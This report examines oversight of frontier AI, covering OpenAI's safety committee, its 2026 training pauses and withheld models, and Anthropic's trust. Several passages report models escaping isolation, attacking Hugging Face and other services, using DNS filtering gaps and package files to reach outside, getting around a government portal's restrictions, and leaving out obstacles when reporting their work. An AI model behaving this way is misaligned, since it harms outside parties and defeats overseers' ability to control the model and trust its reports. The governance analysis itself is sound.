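The Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI moving quickly. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee's decisions on releases. The money would go to charity and not to the members, so the temptation is weaker than it would be with a personal stake. But a director who cares about curing diseases might sincerely think that moving faster would pay for more of that work.

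### How often the committee meets

OpenAI has disclosed very little about the committee's schedule. The 2024 announcements refer to "regular" reports and engagement without giving a frequency, and the California agreement sets no schedule for the committee. Kolter treats its proceedings as confidential.

Tax filings do not show how much time members spend on committee work. American charities file an annual return, Form 990, that estimates each director's weekly hours, but the estimate covers everything the director does for the charity. A figure for Kolter or Seligman would therefore include grants and ordinary board business as well as committee work. The returns also appear long after the work, since a charity can file its return for one year as late as the following November.

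Only other groups have meetings with a published frequency. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter. Nothing requires the Safety and Security Committee to meet either attorney general.

Only a few of the committee's activities are publicly known. It carried out the 90-day review in 2024 and examined o1 before its launch. By May 2026, it had asked for at least two delays. In July 2026, after models under test broke out of their confinement and attacked another company, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee had heard of earlier warning signs that OpenAI staff noticed that spring. An attentive committee would want to learn of such signs within days rather than at a quarterly meeting.

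### What Kolter has said about using the power

Days after the attorneys general published their terms, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one. He thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and he said its remit ranged from weapons and cyberattacks to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health.

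He answered the question six months later, on 12 May 2026, when he testified in the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review on many other occasions, and some of those requests had also delayed a model. Nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority, he said. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, and the live notes by Lopatto and Field record the same two formal requests.

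Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee's power is real. However, he did not identify the models, the problems or the length of the delays, so it is impossible to tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or asked for an extra week of testing. OpenAI was also defending itself in that trial against the charge that it had abandoned its non-profit mission, so it had a strong reason to want the jury to hear about an active committee. But Kolter was under oath, and company records could contradict his account.

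The agreements allow the committee to "require" a halt, but Kolter has spoken both times of requests. He may only have been polite, since a request from someone who can compel you is usually enough. The company may also have cooperated because the requests were easy to meet. As far as anyone outside knows, the committee has never asked managers to hold back a valuable model for months, which is when they would be most likely to push back.

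The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. A committee that asks for missing data before finishing its review can slow a launch without accusing anyone of recklessness, and managers can avoid the next delay by preparing better evidence. If this happened "many" times, the committee probably influences what staff test, though the public would see almost no evidence of it.

Kolter has since said less in public. In September 2026 TechCrunch reported that he had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his views (republished in Ukrainian by Syzov, 2026). When the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, it was Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, who explained why (Beaumont, 2026).

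### Overlapping directors and the attorneys general

Critics doubt that directors can check a company they also run. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Weissman was speaking before Kolter's testimony, and the 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to impose those values. Not For Private Gain argues more carefully that the Foundation's power to appoint and remove company directors is worth little if the company directors hold it themselves, and that even conscientious people would struggle to keep track of which board they were serving at a given moment.

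On safety, though, they now have the same legal duty in both roles, as directors of the company and of the Foundation, which is to consider only the mission. When D'Angelo votes on a release, he is not supposed to weigh stockholders' returns against the public's interests. The practical problem is that the same directors approve budgets and revenue targets that depend on launches, hear mostly from executives, and decide for themselves which questions are about safety and which are commercial. The California agreement requires annual training on their duties, and the company's own chief compliance officer provides part of it.

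The committee's design partly addresses this. Neither its chair nor Christiano has a company vote or answers to company stockholders. They hold two of the five seats, so they need one of the three dual directors to form a majority.

Defenders of the arrangement can also point to oversight by the attorneys general. Jennings represents the non-profit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Both attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. According to Not For Private Gain, this includes cases where the committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Disputes over the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. OpenAI had no such contract under its earlier structure.

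Oversight by the attorneys general gives substantial protection against OpenAI quietly dissolving the committee or moving it into the company, but much less against the committee approving a release it should have stopped. OpenAI does not have to notify them of individual releases. To challenge one, they would need evidence of why the committee agreed to it, from proceedings that its chair regards as confidential, and a court would have to decide whether a judgement about technical risk was a breach of duty. By then customers would have had the model for months. The threat of a lawsuit may still make directors more careful, particularly if they keep minutes.

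Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI who had opposed the restructuring and received a subpoena from OpenAI during the Musk case, told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, provided that the committee could hire staff. He said the commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper". In September 2026 Calvin and four others signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no sign of such staff. The report rated the power to halt releases as "compliant", based on Kolter's testimony, and the rule that directors consider only the mission as "potentially noncompliant", because of that summer's security incidents. The second rating is more an inference from bad results than proof that anyone weighed profits.

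### The planned share sale

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Preparations for the listing have already changed OpenAI's boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY were joining both boards. Their banks are OpenAI customers. Neither man joined the Safety and Security Committee, but both help choose its members.

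By September 2026, OpenAI had not announced any change to the committee for the sale, amended the company's charter since the restructuring, or confirmed that the committee's contractual approval right would survive. The California agreement would slow an attempt to remove the Foundation's control. The Foundation must approve any new class of shares that can vote on directors, with a narrow exception for acquisitions. It must also give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or to losing its right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board may still give up the Foundation's special stock, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the board of the company selling the shares.

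New stockholders would gain some power over directors in any case, because a two-thirds stockholder vote can already remove directors of the company. Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months, and no stockholder vote can remove anyone from a seat at the Foundation. If investors voted D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman off the company's board for holding back a product, that person could remain on the committee and vote to hold back the next one.

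## OpenAI's training pauses and delayed release, August to November 2026

In August and September 2026 OpenAI announced two pauses in training and held back one new model over safety. Kolter never named the models behind the two delays he described in court that May. The later decisions have dates, known causes and some published evidence, so they show more clearly how quickly OpenAI can stop its own work and who takes part.

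### The Hugging Face breach and the first pause

In early July 2026 OpenAI's staff were testing models' hacking skills in an environment that should have had no route to the internet. The models got around the controls and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems, then into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). AI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages as files in an internal service for software packages, which they also used to reach the internet. The service went down on 4 July, and OpenAI began its security response the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

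OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let this work resume case by case. For two weeks, it also paused some reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. The pause covered the latest models intended for deployment, and staff used the time to secure the research environments and extend monitoring.

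OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, 44 days after its response to the breach began. It gave no start date but described the pause in the past tense, so the pause had probably ended before the announcement. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The second reason OpenAI gave for slowing down was Astra, the model it was preparing for release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

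After a few days of internal tests, and with expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out this level of ability. It published the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had already told a reporter, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

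OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for both judgements. Astra had built a working attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath. The new safeguards seemed to work much better than the old ones. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach, which gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

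OpenAI ran these tests itself, though it had promised in August to work with government agencies and some AI safety organisations on testing Astra's capabilities. It had released GPT-6 Astra by 3 September, four weeks after the first warning and two days after the public learned of the model's Critical rating. The US government's pre-release review was voluntary, and the government disclaimed any role in clearing models, while Europe had no pre-release check, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. The outside members of OpenAI's boards and committee were therefore the only outsiders with clear power to stop the launch.

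### The escape on 20 September

On Sunday 20 September an agent in training was trying to answer a research question in an environment without internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to network addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

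OpenAI had announced a rule for such alerts a month earlier. Staff on call were to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation was false. The rule covered reinforcement learning with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If it applied to this run, the staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools from 20 September, the day of the escape, to 1 October. It disclosed the escape on 25 September and abandoned that model's training run in favour of a new one. Before resuming work on its most capable models, it added ways to block the kind of connection involved in the escape at two independent layers.

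Other outsiders learned of incidents much later. TechSpot reported that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. It is unclear when OpenAI noticed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back on 28 September

OpenAI confirmed on Monday 28 September, during the training pause, that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, as The Wall Street Journal had first reported. The Associated Press attributed the decision to security concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, since an agent that keeps trying is more likely to use methods its user never approved.

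The Associated Press reported a delay, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had "chosen not to release" the model. Later events fit the CBS wording slightly better. About seven weeks later, OpenAI announced its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), which compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.1 Astra may never have reached the public.

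According to that announcement, the GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI released them with extra instructions in its coding tool that substantially reduced these omissions. Its managers therefore had to judge which known faults were tolerable, and an outside member could reasonably have judged differently.

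### Who decided, and when

| Decision | Evidence | Discovery to decision | Decision to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's early test results | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI announced it on 18 August |
| Pause work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Internal tests and expert assessments | A few days | One day |
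| Pause training and evaluation of the most capable models | An alert from OpenAI's monitoring system | Same day | Five days |
| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI researchers' concerns | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI confirmed it on 28 September |

Almost all the known evidence came from OpenAI's own staff and systems. The security firm CrowdStrike advised on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on it. But OpenAI had begun restricting its research before any of these outsiders could report. When OpenAI announced the August decisions, it did not name anyone who made them. Jain explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision in public, but it is unclear whether she made it.

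OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the Safety and Security Committee, and neither does the Associated Press report on GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee's only publicly known task that summer was overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

This silence does not show that the committee was absent, since the public learned of the two earlier delays only when Kolter testified. Under OpenAI's rules the committee oversees leadership's decisions on releases, so it should have reviewed GPT-6 Astra before the launch. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* credits it with "final authority" over new models. The committee very probably oversees training as well. Christiano had joined only 11 days before the September escape, so the other four members would have handled most of the summer's reviews.

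Still, OpenAI's silence about the committee's role is weak evidence that the committee did not start any of these pauses. OpenAI has publicised the committee's work before, including in 2024, when it announced that the committee had reviewed o1. In late September 2026 the company faced a Senate investigation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement. If an outside committee had just stopped a launch, it would have been useful to say so, unless managers preferred to take the credit themselves. Most likely, staff raised concerns, managers agreed, and the committee heard about it through its ordinary briefings.

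### "Managing frontier AI risk"

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how the company controls a model from training to release. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it needs a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release.

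The protections differ by stage, as 日本時事新聞 explains in detail:

- **Research.** OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends on isolation and monitoring. Models train without internet access, a change that Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported on 23 October. Groups of OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers for gaps.
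- **Internal deployment.** The model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Beforehand, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether they can monitor its reasoning.
- **External deployment.** Staff run further safety tests and publish the results. Outside organisations test the most capable models, and OpenAI's staff look again at alerts from the internal stage for signs that the model's behaviour has changed.

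Of these steps, the review before internal deployment matters most for outside oversight, because a power limited to releases would not cover internal use.

#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

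Even imperfect safety cases would help part-time outside members, who could read one before a meeting, pick out its weakest assumption and ask an independent expert about it. That is harder to do with a briefing from managers. But OpenAI's staff would still write the safety case and choose the evidence.

#### The 35-second halt

OpenAI also built a central system, called Control Room, that can stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of a halt order. Researchers write many separate programs to train and test models. Because Control Room acts on the computers that run the model, a halt no longer depends on each program having a working stop function. The 35-second lag occurs because the system stores permissions briefly before rechecking them, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, research jobs that use the most advanced models stop producing output.

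This would have fixed part of the problem on 20 September, when the automatic shutdown failed, but not necessarily the slow human response. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, and that day two and a half hours passed between someone acknowledging the alert and someone stopping the run. Under the new arrangements, the monitoring system stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, but people must still judge less obvious behaviour.

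A central switch could also make it easier to carry out an order from outsiders, since one instruction would stop research jobs across the company. 日本時事新聞 does not mention any right for the committee to give that order.

#### Where outside members fit

The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal panel of leaders, may check decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The arrangement is much the same as under the *Preparedness Framework*, which the company now applies from research onwards. Outside members supervise the review but, according to the published description, do not carry it out, and their vote is not required before employees start using a model. The committee's contractual approval right might allow it to insist on a vote, but it would first have to ask, and managers might answer that internal use is not a release.

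Outside members also have no stated role in deciding what OpenAI tells the public. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an account of an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

### Outside experts' reactions

The researchers who commented on the GPT-6.1 Astra decision mostly welcomed it and wanted someone other than OpenAI to be able to check it. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it "great news" that companies were willing to stop a release when safety tests fell short. But he thought such decisions should not depend solely on a voluntary process, and asked for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make them. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause.

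In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield described the delay as a small step and argued that slowing down was beside the point. He wanted governments, not AI companies, to lead in setting enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar" that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

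Baronchelli's caution also applies to judging OpenAI's managers. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether the managers stopped a dangerous model or an ordinary one with irritating faults, so they cannot tell how strict the managers' standard was. Barez's proposal would address this by letting an independent reviewer see the results without OpenAI having to publish them.

On 12 October, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee these systems, especially now that risks appear earlier, during development. The Hugging Face breach and the September escape support this, since both happened before any release decision on the models involved. A committee that acted only at launch could not have prevented either.

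### When managers and outsiders disagree

OpenAI's managers can evidently stop valuable work within days, and sometimes within hours, when their staff bring them evidence. The company wrote in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Such expense and delay make it harder to dismiss the pauses as publicity.

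The circumstances, however, made it unusually easy to agree. OpenAI had concrete incidents to respond to, and its own researchers were worried. Altman was publicly backing a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down, so overruling them would have made him look inconsistent. The halts were also short, and managers decided when to end them.

Outside members may add most when a company is deciding whether to end a pause. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August because it judged that its new requirements were good enough. An agent found a gap that those requirements did not cover 23 days later. The agent may have belonged to a different run, and no reviewer finds every gap. But after weeks of delay, managers have a reason to accept their own repairs, and there is no public evidence that any outsider had to approve the restart.

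These events also do not show what would have happened if OpenAI's managers had rejected the researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. The researchers could have taken their evidence to Kolter's committee, which OpenAI has promised contact with safety staff, and the committee could have ordered a halt. A halt would be harder if the staff were satisfied and only the outside members had doubts. The committee would then be asking managers to give up a launch based on its own technical judgement, and it is not known to have its own engineers.

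## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Its outside trustees affect a model release mainly through the directors they elect, whereas OpenAI's committee can delay a release. Anthropic changed some of the trust's rules when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so parts of the earlier commentary on the trust are now out of date.

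### How trustees choose directors

The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they cannot own its stock directly. The trust holds a single share of Class T common stock, a special class that pays nothing and has no expiry date.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which registered the company's stock sale, the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who together fill a majority of the board's seats. The trust's share carries no vote on the other matters that stockholders decide. Each Class T director has one vote on the board, like any other director.

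Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to pursue a goal, whereas most trusts manage property for named beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. All three are lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, so theirs is an insiders' account.

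The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee," which Anthropic wrote into the documents for an early investment round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect anyone until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to turn it into a trust. Anthropic said it phased in the trust's power because an experiment might need correcting and a young company might work better with fewer people to consult.

At first the trust could fill one of the board's five seats. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch's June 2024 reading of the company's charter, reported that the trust would be able to fill two seats that July and three, a majority, that November. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four. The table shows the board in late October, according to two sources. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) is a pseudonymous analysis of a later version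 of the charter, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) relayed TechCrunch's report on the filing.

| Director | Background | Who elects this seat |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei, chair | President and co-founder | Stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic | Stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust |
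| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company | Trust |
| Vacant | Jay Kreps held this seat until May 2026 | Trust |

### Late appointments and an empty seat

The trust was slow to use its power to elect directors. It was due to elect its first in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Kreps until May 2024. AI Lab Watch checked the charter and found no reason for the delay. A follow-up note to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* criticized the trust for also failing to replace another director who had left.

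These early delays probably made little difference, because the trust could fill only a minority of seats for most of that time. The vacancy that Kreps left in May 2026 matters more. loops presumed that Kreps resigned over a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty on 27 October, the day after Anthropic filed for its share sale.

With the fourth Class T seat empty, the trust had elected three of the six sitting directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote, so Dario Amodei and the two other directors elected by stockholders could outvote the trust's three. The trustees could fill the seat at any time. Perhaps they had trouble finding a qualified person with no ties to Anthropic's many customers and competitors, but five months is a long time to go without a majority that took years to phase in.

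The trust was also short of members, with only three of its five seats filled for about two months before it appointed its newest trustee in October.

### What the trust can and cannot stop

No public document gives the trustees a general veto over a release. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as opaque and able to block important decisions, but the powers in the *Form S-1* are narrower. This description may refer to the trust's ability to act through the directors it elects or to resist changes to its own powers.

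Besides appointing directors, the trust has two ways to find out what the company is doing, one of which is its right to notice under the charter. According to loops, this covers events such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. The trustees could then ask the directors they had elected to prevent the transfer.

Transferring a model seems to mean giving it to someone else, rather than selling access to a model that stays on Anthropic's computers. If so, an ordinary release would not require notice. The clause would matter more if Anthropic proposed to give a powerful model to a government or business partner, which could then use it without Anthropic's safeguards.

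The 2024 version of the charter required five calendar days' notice before anyone sold or transferred stock with at least half of the company's votes. In five days the trustees could meet and lobby the board, but they would struggle to recruit and elect a new director unless they already had a candidate. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a 2% trigger, so that the trust would learn of a gradual takeover early, but said it did not know how much this would burden the company.

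A separate agreement lets trustees ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic may refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding work whose cost clearly exceeds the benefit. The right to ask looks more useful than notice for judging a release, since a trustee could request a model's test results or money to hire an expert to read them. But trustees who do not know that a model has reached a worrying level may not ask in time. The trust also has a role in Anthropic's Risk Reports, the regular assessments of its models' dangers.

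### If the trustees opposed a release

Suppose that in late October 2026 Dario Amodei had wanted to release a new model within a month, and all four trustees had thought it too dangerous. They would have had to learn of the plan from the company's reports, from a director, or by asking.

The trustees would then have tried persuasion. Their official role includes advising both the board and the company's leadership, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced a new trustee in January. Persuasion would probably have been their most successful approach, because talking to the chief executive takes only an afternoon and he knows that the trustees choose most of the board. A promise of two more weeks of testing might have satisfied everyone.

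If he had refused, the trustees could have asked the board to intervene. They have no vote there and cannot dictate how the three Class T directors vote, because each must form an independent view. Even if all three had agreed with the trustees, the vote would have been three against three. Amodei could have broken the tie and released the model, unless his interest in the launch counted as a conflict.

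The trustees could have avoided this by filling the empty seat with someone who shared their concern, which would have given them a majority of four to three. But a director who accepted the seat to stop one product would have had only a few days to understand it, and the other directors would have had good reason to doubt that director's independence.

It would have been harder still if one of the Class T directors had favoured the release. The trustees can remove a Class T director, but the share sale introduced an exception for one of the four seats, which the rules call "designated". If the trustees choose a new person for that seat, or remove the current one without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. Disagreeing with the trustees about a model would presumably not count as misconduct, so removing the designated director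 over such a dispute could go to a vote.

If the trustees had won a majority on the board, it could have ordered the company to hold back the model and dismissed Amodei if he disobeyed. Like OpenAI's directors in November 2023, the board would then have had legal authority over a company whose staff might prefer the chief executive. The trustees would also have had to finish all of this before the launch, because afterwards they would have been trying to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

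Most of these steps depend on people whom the trustees chose earlier and for other reasons. A trust has few quick remedies if it has chosen directors badly, though it may never need to replace one quickly if it chose careful directors years in advance.

### The trustees

| Trustee | Position | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; former managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator | Global health |
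| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security; former adviser to Senator John McCain | National security |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Economics |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard professor; member of JASON, a group that advises the US government | Physics |
| Vacant since August 2026 | | |

Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, which gives the company's leaders a say in who oversees them, but the trustees make the final decision. Trustees serve one-year terms, so the other trustees reconsider each of them every year.

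Only Shah remains of the original five trustees. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who both ran charities, left in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July and described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Stubbs joined in October.

The latest departure raises a question about trustees' independence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But trustees are barred from owning Anthropic stock so that they don't profit if the company does well, and the prospect of a senior job there could also be worth a great deal. A rule that trustees must wait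 a year or two before working for the company would address this with few drawbacks.

None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in his commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, a description that fitted the original group better because it included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's committee. Of the current members, Stubbs has the most relevant technical background. He led large scientific projects, uses AI daily in his research, and has written about reproducing AI-assisted results.

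How much trustees need technical expertise depends on what one expects them to do. Their formal task is to choose directors, for which experience of institutions may be more useful than the ability to read a safety evaluation. Bernanke made large decisions on incomplete information when he ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Fontaine's knowledge of national security is relevant to who might steal or misuse a model. But trustees who want to advise on a particular release, or to judge whether a director handled one well, need someone who can tell them whether the evidence is sound. They can ask the company for resources to hire such a person, though a trustee with Christiano's background would already know which questions to ask the company.

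The board's own safety and risk committee has a similar gap. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan runs a company that must prove to regulators that its drugs are safe, which is good preparation for weighing test results.

#### How often they meet

The public knows almost nothing about the trust's meetings. Anthropic's announcements of new trustees give no schedule, and neither does the lawyers' account of the trust's design. The law does not require the trust to publish filings of its own. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), part of a series due every year, ends with two pages of commentary from the trust. This is some evidence that the trust works regularly, but a yearly statement is little evidence of how quickly the trustees would hear of a problem.

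The trust's only clearly visible decisions are its appointments. There is no public record of it removing a director or asking to delay a model. As with OpenAI's committee before Kolter testified, the lack of a public record does not rule out private objections by the trustees.

### Who can override the trust

The answer has changed at least once. Readers who rely on documents from 2023 or 2024 will get the wrong one.

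#### The 2023 failsafe

From the beginning, Anthropic allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company called this a "failsafe" and argued that new structures are rarely right on the first try. The required majority would rise as the trust's power grew. Morley and colleagues described two other ways to change the trust, both of which required the trustees' agreement. The trustees could act with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors.

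The percentages became public in 2024, when AI Lab Watch obtained the charter. Before November 2025, there were two ways to reach the threshold for changing the trust's rights:

- simple majorities, counted separately, of the founders' voting stock, of the stock from the first major investment round and of the other investors' voting stock; or
- 75% of all the votes together, leaving out the trust's own share.

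From November 2025, weakening the trust through the charter required either 85% of all votes or a combination of 75% of the founders' stock, half of the stock from the first round and 75% of the other investors' stock. Either way, 75% of the board also had to agree. Once the trust had elected three of the five directors, at least two of those three would have had to vote for the change. AI Lab Watch thought that this protected the trust well against changes to the charter, but warned that the trust agreement, still secret then, might offer an easier way to weaken it.

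#### October 2026, before the share sale

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, and on 7 October loops reported that nothing in it let other stockholders override the trust. Under the charter, the Class T share could become ordinary stock only if the trust consented and several groups of stockholders approved by large majorities. loops therefore concluded that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement.

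This seems to conflict with the 2024 reading, in which stockholders could change the trust's rights by amending the charter. Anthropic may have altered the relevant clauses, or the two writers may have interpreted the same clauses differently, because AI Lab Watch had noticed that one clause seemed to protect the trust for as long as its share existed, while another set the vote needed to change its rights. Both writers agreed that the public needed to see the trust agreement. Anthropic filed it with the *Form S-1*, as one of 33 exhibits that Rijo (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

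#### The rules since November 2026

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the sale had closed by 21 November. The new share structure, which has five classes of stock, therefore applies.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
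| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of directors outside Class T |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | One share, held by the trust | The election and removal of Class T directors |

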